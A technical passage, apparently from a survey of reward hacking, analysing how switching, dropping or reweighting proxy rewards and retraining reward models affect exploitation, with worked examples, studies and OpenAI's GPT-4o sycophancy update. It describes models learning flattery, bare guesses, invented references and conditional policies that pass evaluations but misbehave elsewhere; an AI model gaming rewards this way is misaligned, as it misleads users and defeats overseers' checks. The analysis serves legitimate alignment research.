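A simple example has one parameter x, whose intended optimum is 0, and two proxy losses, ½(x − c − 1)² and ½(x − c + 1)². Their minima are at c + 1 and c − 1, so they share an error of c, and their remaining errors are +1 and −1. With a step size of 0.1, each step moves x a tenth of the way to the current proxy's minimum.

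If developers switch every n steps, x eventually swings by the same amount a above and below c. A phase that starts at c − a is 1 + a away from the minimum at c + 1, and it ends 1 − a away. So 1 − a = 0.9ⁿ(1 + a), which gives

a = (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 + 0.9ⁿ)

| Steps between switches | Swing around c | Range of x if c = 0 | Range of x if c = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 1.95 to 2.05 |
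| 10 | 0.48 | −0.48 to 0.48 | 1.52 to 2.48 |
| 200 | nearly 1 | −1 to 1 | 1 to 3 |

With c = 0, switching at every step removes almost all of the error, but switching every 200 steps removes none of it, because x has time to reach each proxy's minimum. The final model then depends on which proxy came last. With c = 2, even the fastest switching leaves x near 2, which is worse than training only on the proxy with its minimum at 1.

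Switching doesn't delay the shared error either. The gradients of the two proxies are (x − c) − 1 and (x − c) + 1. The 1 changes sign at every switch, but the x − c term is in both gradients and pushes x toward the shared error c at every step. Starting from x = 0 with c = 2, ten steps of alternation bring x to about 1.3.

Fast alternation has nearly the same effect as sampling from a fixed mixture. If the proxy with its minimum at c + 1 is used for a share w of the steps, x settles near c + 2w − 1. Developers who knew that c was 0.5 could set w to a quarter and bring x close to 0. If c is 2, both minima lie on the same side of the goal, so no weighting can bring x to it.

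### Exploits that survive a switch

Some flaws take little training to exploit. The chatbot in the earlier examples flattered in 10% of its answers before reinforcement learning began, so training only had to make flattery more common. An exploit that the model almost never produces at first usually takes longer to become common, so switching objectives should protect better against such exploits than against those the model already produces fairly often.

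Switching early protects the model only if the new proxy penalises what the old one wrongly rewarded, because a pause doesn't undo earlier training. In the two-proxy example, each proxy pushes against the other's separate error. Suppose instead that one proxy rewards flattery and the other neither rewards nor penalises it. Flattery then grows during training on the first proxy and stays roughly constant during training on the second, apart from any pull from a KL penalty. After 100 steps of alternation, the model flatters about as much as it would after 50 uninterrupted steps on the first proxy.

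### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested switching the objective at every training step. They trained Qwen3 language models on medical and science questions, using a rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt. A second language model, the judge, marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. At each step, they left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria. All 16 responses to a prompt were scored on the same criteria, so their scores remained comparable.

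Every 20 steps, a stronger judge not used in training also graded the model on questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the largest medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores, in per cent, over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size | Medical: no dropout | Medical: 30% | Medical: 50% | Science: no dropout | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
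| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout usually helped but didn't stop the decline. Without dropout, the largest science model peaked at 67.5% and then lost 21.5 points. It lost 18.0 points from its peak with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%, which is still about three quarters of the loss without dropout. Developers who could detect the peak without dropout would gain more by stopping there than by continuing with dropout. However, the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per token, so they can use it only occasionally.

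The criteria also shared flaws. The same judge graded all of them, so dropout could not remove that judge's general weaknesses. Some criteria were also nearly identical in meaning. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, the requirement is removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped or kept each group as a whole, which further improved the stronger judge's scores at the same dropout rate.

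These gains are weak evidence for changing the objective during training, because random dropout draws the criteria from the same distribution at every step and so barely changes the objective. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, dropout only scales every response's expected advantage over its group by the same factor. It also adds noise, which is greatest for responses whose lead depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this discourages reliance on any one criterion, but they call it an intuition, not an established mechanism.

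In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for solving mathematics problems, for answering briefly and, as a deliberately flawed criterion, for giving a negative number as the final answer. Rubric Dropout, which leaves out some rewards at random, did not stop the models from exploiting the rewards for brevity and negative answers, and far fewer of their answers were correct. Those two rewards were easier to earn than the one for correctness, so dropout still favoured the shortcuts.

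### When the input reveals the proxy

A network may also learn a separate behaviour for each proxy. Suppose the input shows which of the two quadratic proxies is in force, and the network uses a different parameter for each. Training then changes a parameter only while its own proxy is in force. If both parameters start at c and the proxies alternate at every step, then after 100 steps each parameter has been updated 50 times and is within 0.01 of its own proxy's minimum. The two parameters still average c, but the network never uses their average.

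Prompts often provide such a cue. For instance, the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training used different rewards for mathematics problems and general requests, which are easy to tell apart.

*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* proposes that the outcome depends on two factors. One is how much computation it takes to tell the objectives apart. The other is the pressure to share machinery, which grows when skills transfer between objectives and when the objectives change often relative to the cost of keeping separate machinery. The post predicts three outcomes:

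| Conditions | Outcome | The post's term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One mechanism serves every objective | The network keeps that mechanism throughout | Ecological generalist |
| The objectives conflict and are easy to tell apart | Behaviour depends on which objective the network detects | Conditional policy |
| The objectives conflict and are hard to tell apart | Each phase partly overwrites the last | Strategy churn |

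All three have counterparts in the two-proxy example. Separate parameters produce a conditional policy, and switching every 200 steps without a cue produces churn. The movement towards c serves both proxies, so it persists as a general mechanism would, although c may itself be an error. A mechanism that works under every objective may reflect what the designers want or exploit a weakness that all their proxies share.

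According to the post, real systems will probably combine the three, and none of them is clearly safer than a model that exploits one objective. A conditional policy could behave well in every evaluation but badly elsewhere if the evaluations resemble only one of its training objectives. The post also suggests reducing the conflict between objectives. For example, if a coding environment rewards programs that merely pass the tests, developers can add an instruction asking for such programs. With this technique, called inoculation prompting, exploiting the tests counts as following instructions, which fits the helpful behaviour that the rest of training rewards.

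The post calls its scheme a best guess and reports no experiments. One commenter objected that a conditional policy is also a single structure that works everywhere, so it meets the definition of a generalist. One of the post's writers agreed that all three outcomes are generalists in some sense, but said that behaviour depends on the time step in churn and on features of the environment in a conditional policy. A model that misbehaves only after a trigger phrase could then count as either a generalist or a conditional policy. On this reading, the categories are different ways to describe a network and may not correspond to different internal mechanisms.

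The same commenter asked why a network would learn to choose between behaviours. If developers train first on objective A and then on objective B, a single behaviour is always right within each period. The network has a reason to keep both behaviours and learn when to use each only if the periods overlap or the objectives alternate repeatedly. The post's writer replied that they had meant repeated alternation, for example between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

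Switching frequently between proxies stops a network from settling on any one of them, but it also creates an incentive to learn which proxy is in force. Switching only once removes that incentive but leaves the network more time to exploit each proxy.

Another commenter proposed the speed of switching as a third factor, arguing that slower switching should make overwriting more likely. The post now includes speed as part of the pressure to share machinery.

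### Changing tasks in a regression experiment

In *Temporal Task Diversity*, Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026) studied how the speed of change affects what a network learns. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on linear regression tasks, each defined by a hidden list of eight coefficients. The transformer saw a series of inputs and noisy outputs from one task and had to predict the next output.

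The transformer can do this in two ways. It can memorise the training tasks, compare the examples with each one and average the tasks that fit best. Or it can estimate the coefficients from the examples alone with ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks the estimates slightly towards zero. Suppose there is one coefficient, the memorised tasks have coefficients of 1 and 3, and the examples point clearly to 2.6. The memorising method uses a coefficient near 3, while ridge regression uses one near 2.6. Memorising is more accurate on the training tasks, but ridge regression also works on new ones.

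Earlier work had shown that transformers memorise when the training set has few tasks and learn something close to ridge regression when it has many. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues let the tasks change during training. In one version, every task moved slightly at each step. In another, each task kept its coefficients for a while and then got new ones, up to 999 times per run. They trained a separate model for each speed of change and each number of simultaneous tasks, from 2 to 4,096, and repeated the runs with seven random seeds.

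When tasks changed faster, transformers needed fewer simultaneous tasks to shift from memorising them to using a general method, ridge regression. With 32 tasks that were fixed or changed very slowly, the transformer memorised the current tasks and updated its memory as they changed. When the tasks changed faster, its predictions shifted towards ridge regression. Training became unstable when there were very few tasks and they changed very fast.

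The experiment ruled out two explanations. Some transformers kept memorising for hundreds of thousands of steps, so they weren't weighing all their past data equally, as an ideal Bayesian learner with a fixed model would. If they had been, the order of the tasks wouldn't have mattered and long runs would always have ended in ridge regression. The total number of tasks seen during training doesn't explain which transformers memorised either, because many did so even after seeing more tasks than had led to ridge regression when the tasks were fixed.

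Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues could not decide between two other explanations. The transformer may respond to the number of tasks it has seen recently, or training may favour methods that the transformer doesn't have to relearn whenever the tasks change. Faster change increases both the number of recent tasks and the amount of relearning that memorising requires. They suggest testing the two explanations separately by cycling through a fixed pool of tasks, which would limit the number of different tasks but still make memorising require frequent relearning.

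One of the researchers, commenting on the forum post, compared the constant re-memorising to strategy churn and ridge regression to the ecological generalist. The parallel supports the prediction that slow change favours overwriting. It is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because the transformers had no flawed proxy to exploit. Squared error measured success throughout, and ridge regression was the better method for new tasks. With flawed reward models, the method that keeps scoring well after every change could be one that exploits all the models.

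### Reweighting and the covariance condition

Developers more often combine several rewards into one weighted sum than alternate between them, and they may change the weights during training. The central result of *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) is a condition for when training on the combined score raises one of the rewards.

Let s(y) be the combined score of a response y and r(y) one of the rewards in it. A small update that raises s but stays close to the current policy π gives

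π⁺(y) ∝ π(y) exp(ηs(y))

This is the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, with the current policy as the reference and a small number η in place of 1/β. For small η, exp(ηs) is about 1 + ηs. Substituting this and dividing by the sum of the new probabilities changes the average of r by

η[average of r × s − (average of r)(average of s)] = η Cov(r, s)

plus an error of order η². The averages are over the current policy's responses to a prompt, and the total change is the average over prompts. A reward therefore rises if responses with high combined scores also tend to earn more of that reward, and falls if they tend to earn less.

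The covariance between the proxy and the intended reward can change sign during training even if the weights stay the same. In the earlier example with flattering, plain and garbled answers, it falls from 1.33 at the start to −0.25 once the garbled answers have disappeared.

Changing the weights can also reverse the sign. If the combined score is Σλⱼrⱼ, then

Cov(r, s) = Σλⱼ Cov(r, rⱼ)

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, 50% are short and 1% are both, with a reward of 1 for each property. The variance of correctness is 0.09, and its covariance with shortness is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. With both weights at 1, the covariance of correctness with the combined score is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05, so correctness rises. If developers triple the weight on shortness, that covariance becomes 0.09 − 0.12 = −0.03, and correctness falls. The combined score rises in both cases because its covariance with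 itself is its variance, which is positive.

Lu and Jiang trained three small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On some of these models, every established method they tested for combining rewards improved some objectives at the expense of others. Their own method increases the weight of any reward whose covariance falls below a target. It balanced the three objectives better, although another method was sometimes slightly more accurate. The method can protect only the rewards it measures. If a reward is a flawed proxy, keeping its covariance positive makes the flawed score rise.

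Lu and Jiang also prove that the combined score satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition under assumptions that include a single best response that beats all others by a margin. The convergence guarantee holds only if the constant μ in this condition is positive. That requires the policy to already give the best response enough probability, and the network's outputs not to be far more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others. If μ stays positive, training approaches the highest combined score, though they point out that an individual reward can still fall along the way. The theorem also assumes a fixed combined score, so it doesn't directly cover methods that keep changing the weights during training, including their own.

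A reward can do harm even when its weight is small. Li and colleagues trained models with one reward for correct mathematics answers and another for answers shorter than 200 tokens. With equal weights, Qwen3-4B ended up giving bare guesses about 9 tokens long. It solved 22% of held-out problems within four attempts, compared with 63% when correctness was the only reward. When brevity had a weight of 0.1 and correctness 0.9, it still solved only 21%.

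GRPO's rescaling helps explain why. Suppose a prompt is so hard that none of eight responses is correct, but four are short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short responses score 0.1 and the long ones 0. GRPO rescales these scores to 1 and −1, as it would with a weight of 0.5. Lowering the weight therefore doesn't reduce the incentive for brevity on such prompts.

The weight that works can also differ between models. When Li and colleagues rewarded negative answers instead of short ones, a weight of 0.1 was harmless for Qwen3-4B, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B eventually gave almost only negative answers at every weight they tried, from 0.1 to 0.5. They had more success when they rewarded shortness only in correct answers: a wrong answer scored 0, a correct one ½, and a correct and short one 1. With this rule, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of the problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than when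 only correctness was rewarded.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, in which added rewards weakened an existing restraint. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

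The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers.

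Changes to an objective that pass separate tests can still fail when combined. Suppose the primary reward scores a plain answer 1 higher than a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If only one signal is added, the plain answer still leads by 0.4, so training reduces flattery, though more weakly than under the primary reward alone. If both are added, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and training increases flattery. The covariance between plainness and the combined score has changed from positive to negative, even though the primary reward is unchanged.

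OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment. It doesn't give the reward weights or results from training without each change, so outsiders can't tell how much user feedback contributed. Each update also involved a new round of training after pre-training, so the company may have changed the rewards between runs rather than during one.

OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the other evaluations looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Its user trials normally measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so flattery that earned a thumbs-up in training could also earn one in the trial.

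## When the objective responds to the model being trained

A chatbot that learns from user ratings is trained on ratings of its own answers. Training changes the answers, which changes the ratings, so the next round of training has a different objective. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely.

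Let D(x) be the distribution of the data that appear once a model with parameters x is in use, and let ℓ(z; x) be that model's loss on a data point z. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced:

xₜ₊₁ = the x that minimises the average of ℓ(z; x) over data z from D(xₜ)

A model is stable if retraining it on the data that results from deploying it would leave it unchanged. Suppose the loss is ½(x − z)², for which the best x is the mean of the data, and deploying x produces data with mean 2 + 0.5x. Starting from x = 0, repeated retraining gives 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and approaches 4. The point x = 4 is stable because the data it produces also has mean 4.

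### The condition for convergence

Whether retraining converges depends on three constants:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- β is a smoothness constant. If a data point moves by d, the gradient of its loss changes by at most βd, and the same limit applies when the parameters move by d. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)
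- γ is the strong-convexity constant, previously written μ. (Here γ is not the step size.)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

To see why, take two models a distance d apart. Their data distributions differ by at most εd, so at any given parameters the gradients of their two losses differ by at most βεd. At the minimiser of the second loss, that loss has zero gradient, so the gradient of the first loss is at most βεd. Strong convexity makes the gradient of the first loss at least γ times the distance from its own minimiser, so the two minimisers are at most εβd/γ apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining therefore brings any two models closer together. Retraining doesn't move the stable point, so it brings any other model closer to that point.

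In the example, β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.5, so each round halves the distance to 4. If the mean of the data were 2 + x, ε would be 1, and retraining would add 2 to x every round. Cutler and colleagues use an example of this form to show that a stable point may not exist once ε reaches γ/β.

With a fixed objective, strong convexity mainly makes training faster. When the objective responds to the model, convergence can depend on strong convexity, however weak the response is. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that amounts to minimizing the loss xz, where x is between −1 and 1 and every data point z equals ε times the current x. If x is positive, the data are positive, and retraining moves x to −1. The data then become negative, and retraining moves x to 1. It keeps alternating between −1 and 1 unless it starts at 0. Adding (γ/2)x² makes the loss strongly convex. Each retraining then replaces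 x with −εx/γ, so x converges to 0 if ε < γ.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

In another of their examples, a model forecasts a number x between 0 and 1, with the loss (z − x)². The outcome z is 1 if x is below ½ and 0 otherwise. For instance, x could be the predicted congestion on a road that drivers crowd onto if the forecast is low and avoid if it is high. Retraining produces the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, each as wrong as possible. There is no stable point. The outcome jumps when x crosses ½, so no finite ε can limit the reaction. The best forecast is ½, which has a loss of ¼ instead of 1.

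Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace this problem back to economics. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, some forecast will come true even after it is published. Retraining may not find that forecast, however. If a forecast of x leads to congestion of 1 − x, a forecast of ½ comes true, but retraining from 0 alternates between 1 and 0. In this case β and γ are both 2 and ε is 1, exactly at the threshold. If drivers reacted half as strongly, so that congestion was 0.75 − 0.5x, retraining from 0 would give 0.75, 0.375, 0.5625 and so on, converging to ½.

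### Stable and optimal points

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, but another model might have a lower loss on the data that other model would produce. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average loss when each is measured on the data it produces.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The coin has a visible feature s, which is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + xs. The true probability is

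½ + 0.2s + 0.25xs

The coin's own bias is 0.2, and the forecast adds to it with a sensitivity ε of 0.25. With squared error as the loss, each retraining matches the forecast to the latest data and so replaces x with 0.2 + 0.25x. Starting from x = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, and converges to 0.2/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.267. The optimum is 0.2/(1 − 2 × 0.25), or 0.4. The table shows both models' forecasts for s = +1.

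| Model | x | Forecast of heads | True probability | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads, but it has a lower loss than the stable model because its forecasts make the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (fitting the current data better) from steering (changing the data to make them easier to predict). Moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on the current data by 0.018, but the resulting change in the data lowers the loss by 0.027.

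Stable and optimal points are close together if the model has little influence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex loss, the distance between them is at most 2ε/γ times the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. In the coin example, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.13.

A stable point is much easier to recognise than an optimal one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can check stability by retraining on the current model's data, but checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would produce. Searching for the optimum directly can also fail, because a model's average loss on its own data can be concave in the parameters even when retraining converges, as Perdomo and colleagues show.

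### Reusing data from earlier rounds

Retraining on the newest data alone can overshoot. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) therefore train on mixtures of data from several rounds. Suppose congestion is 1 − x again, and each forecast after the first two is the average congestion over the last two rounds. The forecasts are now 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, and they converge to ½.

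Averaging doesn't stabilize training if the model's influence reinforces itself too strongly. In the earlier example, where the mean of the data is 2 + x, averaging slows the growth of x from 2 to about 1.33 per round but doesn't stop it.

Khorsandi and colleagues prove that averaging two rounds slightly widens the range of problems on which retraining is guaranteed to converge. Their condition uses the ratio √ε M/γ instead of εβ/γ, where M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction and γ measures strong convexity in the prediction. They measure ε with the chi-squared divergence, which compares the probabilities of data points instead of the distances between them. Retraining on the newest data converges if this ratio is below 1, and averaging the last two rounds raises the threshold to 2/√3, about 1.155. The two thresholds are directly comparable only if the model's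 influence barely changes how far apart two models' predictions are on average. Averaging more rounds also works, but so far two rounds have given the best threshold.

They also show a limit on what any mixture can gain under the original assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues. In the worst case, retraining on the newest data multiplies the distance to the stable point by εβ/γ each round, and no mixture of past data can guarantee a factor below half of that. If εβ/γ is 0.8, for example, no mixture can guarantee a factor below 0.4.

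In a credit-scoring simulation based on real loan data, rejected applicants could change some of their features. Using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss caused by the model's own influence, particularly in the early rounds. Using more rounds helped further, but by less each time, while the memory and time required grew in proportion to the number of rounds used.

### Adding drift from outside

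If the data also drift for reasons unrelated to the model, the stable point itself moves. As long as εβ < γ, the tracking-error bound of Cutler and colleagues keeps its earlier form, up to constant factors. The strong-convexity constant becomes γ − εβ, and the drift Δ is now the distance that the stable point moves per step. With η for the step size, the noise and drift terms are

ησ²/(γ − εβ) and (Δ/((γ − εβ)η))²

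As εβ approaches γ, both terms grow without limit.

Suppose the mean of the data is mₜ + 0.5x, where mₜ rises by 0.01 per step, and β and γ are 1. The stable point is 2mₜ, so it moves by 0.02 per step, and γ − εβ is 0.5. With a step size of 0.072, x trails the stable point by 0.56 on average, four times the lag without feedback. If the gradient noise has a variance of 1, feedback raises the lowest mean squared error achievable with a constant step size from 0.057 to about 0.23.

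Feedback in the opposite direction, such as a mean of mₜ − 0.5x, would make tracking easier. The bound depends only on the size of the influence, so it has to allow for the harmful direction.

These results concern the distance to the stable point. Cutler and colleagues need the stricter condition εβ < γ/2 to bound the gap in loss.

### A policy and its reward model

In RLHF, the reward model influences its own training data through the policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such loop. In each round, developers sample a prompt and two answers from the current policy, ask which answer is better and add the result to the earlier comparisons. They then refit the reward model and train the policy again. Keeping all the comparisons has a similar effect to averaging over past rounds.

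A weaker KL penalty makes the data more sensitive to changes in the scores. In the chatbot example with a plain and a flattering answer, changing the gap between their scores by 0.1 changes the optimal share of flattering answers by at most 2.5 percentage points when the penalty strength is 1, and by up to 25 points when it is 0.1.

New pairs affect the reward model only if they change which scores fit best. If the reward model could match people's preferences on every pair, and the policy kept producing every kind of pair, the same scores would fit best no matter how often each kind appeared.

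A reward model that is too simple to match all preferences can make retraining unstable. Suppose people like answers of 300 words best, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. If current answers are shorter than 300 words, it learns to reward length, and if they are longer, it learns to penalise it. Let the reference policy write 200 words on average, and let each round of training change the average length from m to

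200 + k(300 − m)

A weaker KL penalty makes k larger. With k = 0.5, retraining from 200 words gives lengths of 250, 225 and 237.5 words and converges to 233. With k = 2, there is a better stable point at 267 words, but retraining takes the length from 200 to 400 and then to 0. If developers moved the reward model only halfway to its new fit in each round, the lengths would be 300, 250 and 275 and would converge to 267.

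Several premises of the convergence theorem fail for neural networks trained in this way:

| Premise | What happens in RLHF |
| --- | --- |
| The loss is strongly convex in the parameters | A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights |
| Each round finds the exact minimiser | Training stops after a limited number of steps |
| The data depend only on the latest model | A policy that continues from the last round still carries effects of earlier reward models |
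| The data react weakly to the model | With a weak KL penalty, small changes in the scores can change the policy a lot |
| Each round has enough data | The number of samples that the theory requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the data |

The last requirement can't practically be met for text. Perdomo and colleagues guarantee that retraining on samples gets within a distance r of the stable point if each round has on the order of 1/(εr)ᵐ samples, where m is the number of dimensions in each data point. If εr is 0.1 and m is only ten, far lower than for text, that is about ten billion samples per round.

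*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids the first failed premise by assuming that the data depend on the model's predictions and not directly on its weights. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, and squared error meets this condition even for a neural network. In exchange, the data must react smoothly in terms of the chi-squared divergence, which is a stricter requirement than one based on the earth mover's distance. Retraining then converges to a single set of predictions if the set of functions that the network can represent is convex, meaning that it contains every average of two of its members. For a network of fixed size, this set usually isn't convex, so the theorem guarantees only that retraining reaches a small region around a stable classifier.

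Even strong convexity in the predictions is a problem for reward models. The curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the gap between the two answers' scores is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer. This curvature is 0.25 when the gap is zero but only about 0.00005 when the gap is 10, so a confident reward model has a very small strong convexity constant γ.

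### Training the reward model and policy together

Developers can treat reward learning and policy learning as a single bilevel problem instead of alternating between full rounds of each. The outer problem is to find the reward model that best predicts people's comparisons. The inner problem is to find the best policy for that reward model, and this policy produces the pairs that people compare.

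The gradient of the outer loss has two parts, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) shows for policies with a KL penalty. The first part improves the predictions on the current pairs. The second accounts for how the update changes the pairs, and following it makes pairs with a high loss less common. In ordinary retraining, only the first part is used to search for a stable point. Using both parts leads towards an optimal point instead. In the coin example, the first part is zero at the stable point, x = 0.267, and the two parts cancel at the optimal point, x = 0.4.

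The second part can steer the policy in an unhelpful direction. Even a perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.69 on a pair when people are evenly split, and 0.20 when 95% of them agree. The policy can therefore lower the outer loss by producing pairs with an obvious winner, even if its answers are no better.

Solving the inner problem from scratch after every change to the reward model would take a lot of computation. Two-timescale methods instead update both models at every iteration, with much larger steps for the policy. The policy is then trained on a drifting objective and lags behind the optimum for the current reward model. If the reward model's steps shrink faster than the policy's, this lag also shrinks, and the reward model is trained on pairs close to those the optimal policy would generate.

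*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for such a method. The algorithm updates the reward model slowest, the policy faster and the estimates of future reward fastest. It avoids second derivatives by training two policies, one on the reward alone and one on the reward minus a small multiple of the outer loss. It then estimates the second part of the gradient by comparing how the two policies' average rewards respond to a small change in the reward model.

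With a fixed bonus for randomness in the policy's choices, the reward model's step size shrinks like k^(−2/3) after k steps and the policy's like k^(−1/2), so the policy's step size grows tenfold relative to the reward model's over a million steps. The bound on the smallest expected squared gradient of the outer loss up to step k then falls roughly like k^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many samples. If the bonus fades out, so that the method solves the original problem without a bonus, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many samples.

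*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) reduces the factor of eight to four. It uses the exponential formula for the optimal policy to estimate how that policy responds to the reward. The method trains the policy for several steps before each reward update. Unlike the previous best result, it does not assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for the outer loss. However, if the network cannot represent every policy that the formula requires, the gradient estimate contains an error that more samples don't remove.

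Both results guarantee only that the gradient of the outer loss becomes small, which can happen at a poor solution. Zeng and colleagues also assume finitely many situations and actions, and a policy that stores a separate number for each combination of the two. Their method did better than comparable methods at training a small language model to write cheerful tweets, but the theorem doesn't cover that network. According to *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), most analyses assume that the policy faces no constraints, so they would not directly apply if developers imposed a hard limit on KL divergence instead of a penalty.

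### When a stable point is a hacked one

Suppose a chatbot can support its answers with genuine references or with invented ones that look slightly more convincing. Raters don't look up the references, and they prefer the answer with invented ones 73% of the time. The reward model learns to score that answer 1 higher. If the reference policy invents references in 10% of its answers, the optimal policy with a KL penalty of strength 1 invents them in 23%.

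Developers now collect new comparisons from this policy and retrain the reward model. Raters still prefer the invented references 73% of the time, so the best scores and the policy stay the same. The system has reached a stable point, so further retraining would change nothing. If developers also reset the reference policy between rounds, the share of invented references would rise to 45% after the second round and 69% after the third, even though the reward model would stay the same.

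Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never provide evidence against it. In RLHF, the comparisons can't reveal an error that the raters share. A performatively optimal reward model would miss such errors too, since the raters' comparisons also determine its loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that RLHF can amplify raters' biases as well as errors in the reward model.

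Retraining can still correct errors that the raters don't share. For example, the first reward model might have scored invented references highly only because its training data contained no examples of them. Once the policy starts producing them, new comparisons can correct the score if raters notice that the references are invented.

They needn't notice it every time. Suppose raters who spot an invented reference always choose the genuine answer, and the others choose as before. With the original reference policy and a penalty of strength 1, retraining leads to these stable points:

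| Invented references that raters spot | Preference for the invented version | Score gap in its favour | Share of answers with invented references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 | 23% |
| 20% | 58% | 0.34 | 14% |
| 32% | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 50% | 37% | −0.55 | 6% |

If raters spot fewer than about 32% of the invented references, the reward model still rewards inventing them, however often developers retrain it. To get past that threshold, developers need information that isn't in the policy's answers, which raters could provide, for instance, by looking the references up. Checking half of the comparisons this way would reduce the share of answers with invented references to 6%.

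## Experiments that update the reward while the policy exploits it

Fresh comparisons can correct many errors in a reward model, and researchers have been retraining reward models alongside the policy for almost a decade. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which behaviour was better. They kept collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model while the policy trained. Because this made the reward non-stationary, they chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly based on the scores of its recent behaviour. Methods that rely mainly on stored estimates of future reward, such as Q-values, have to revise those estimates whenever the reward changes.

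"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested collecting every comparison at the start and never updating the reward model, and some policies learned bizarre behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on endlessly. The early comparisons came from unskilled play, so the reward model had learned only part of what makes play good.

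### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the RLHF cycle four times. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts and a judge picked the better answer. They trained a reward model on these choices, then trained a policy to maximise its scores. They used a larger reward model as the judge in place of people, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they could compare the trained model's scores with the judge's throughout. The judge had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and most of the trained reward models 70 million. Nearly every version of the experiment used eight random seeds.

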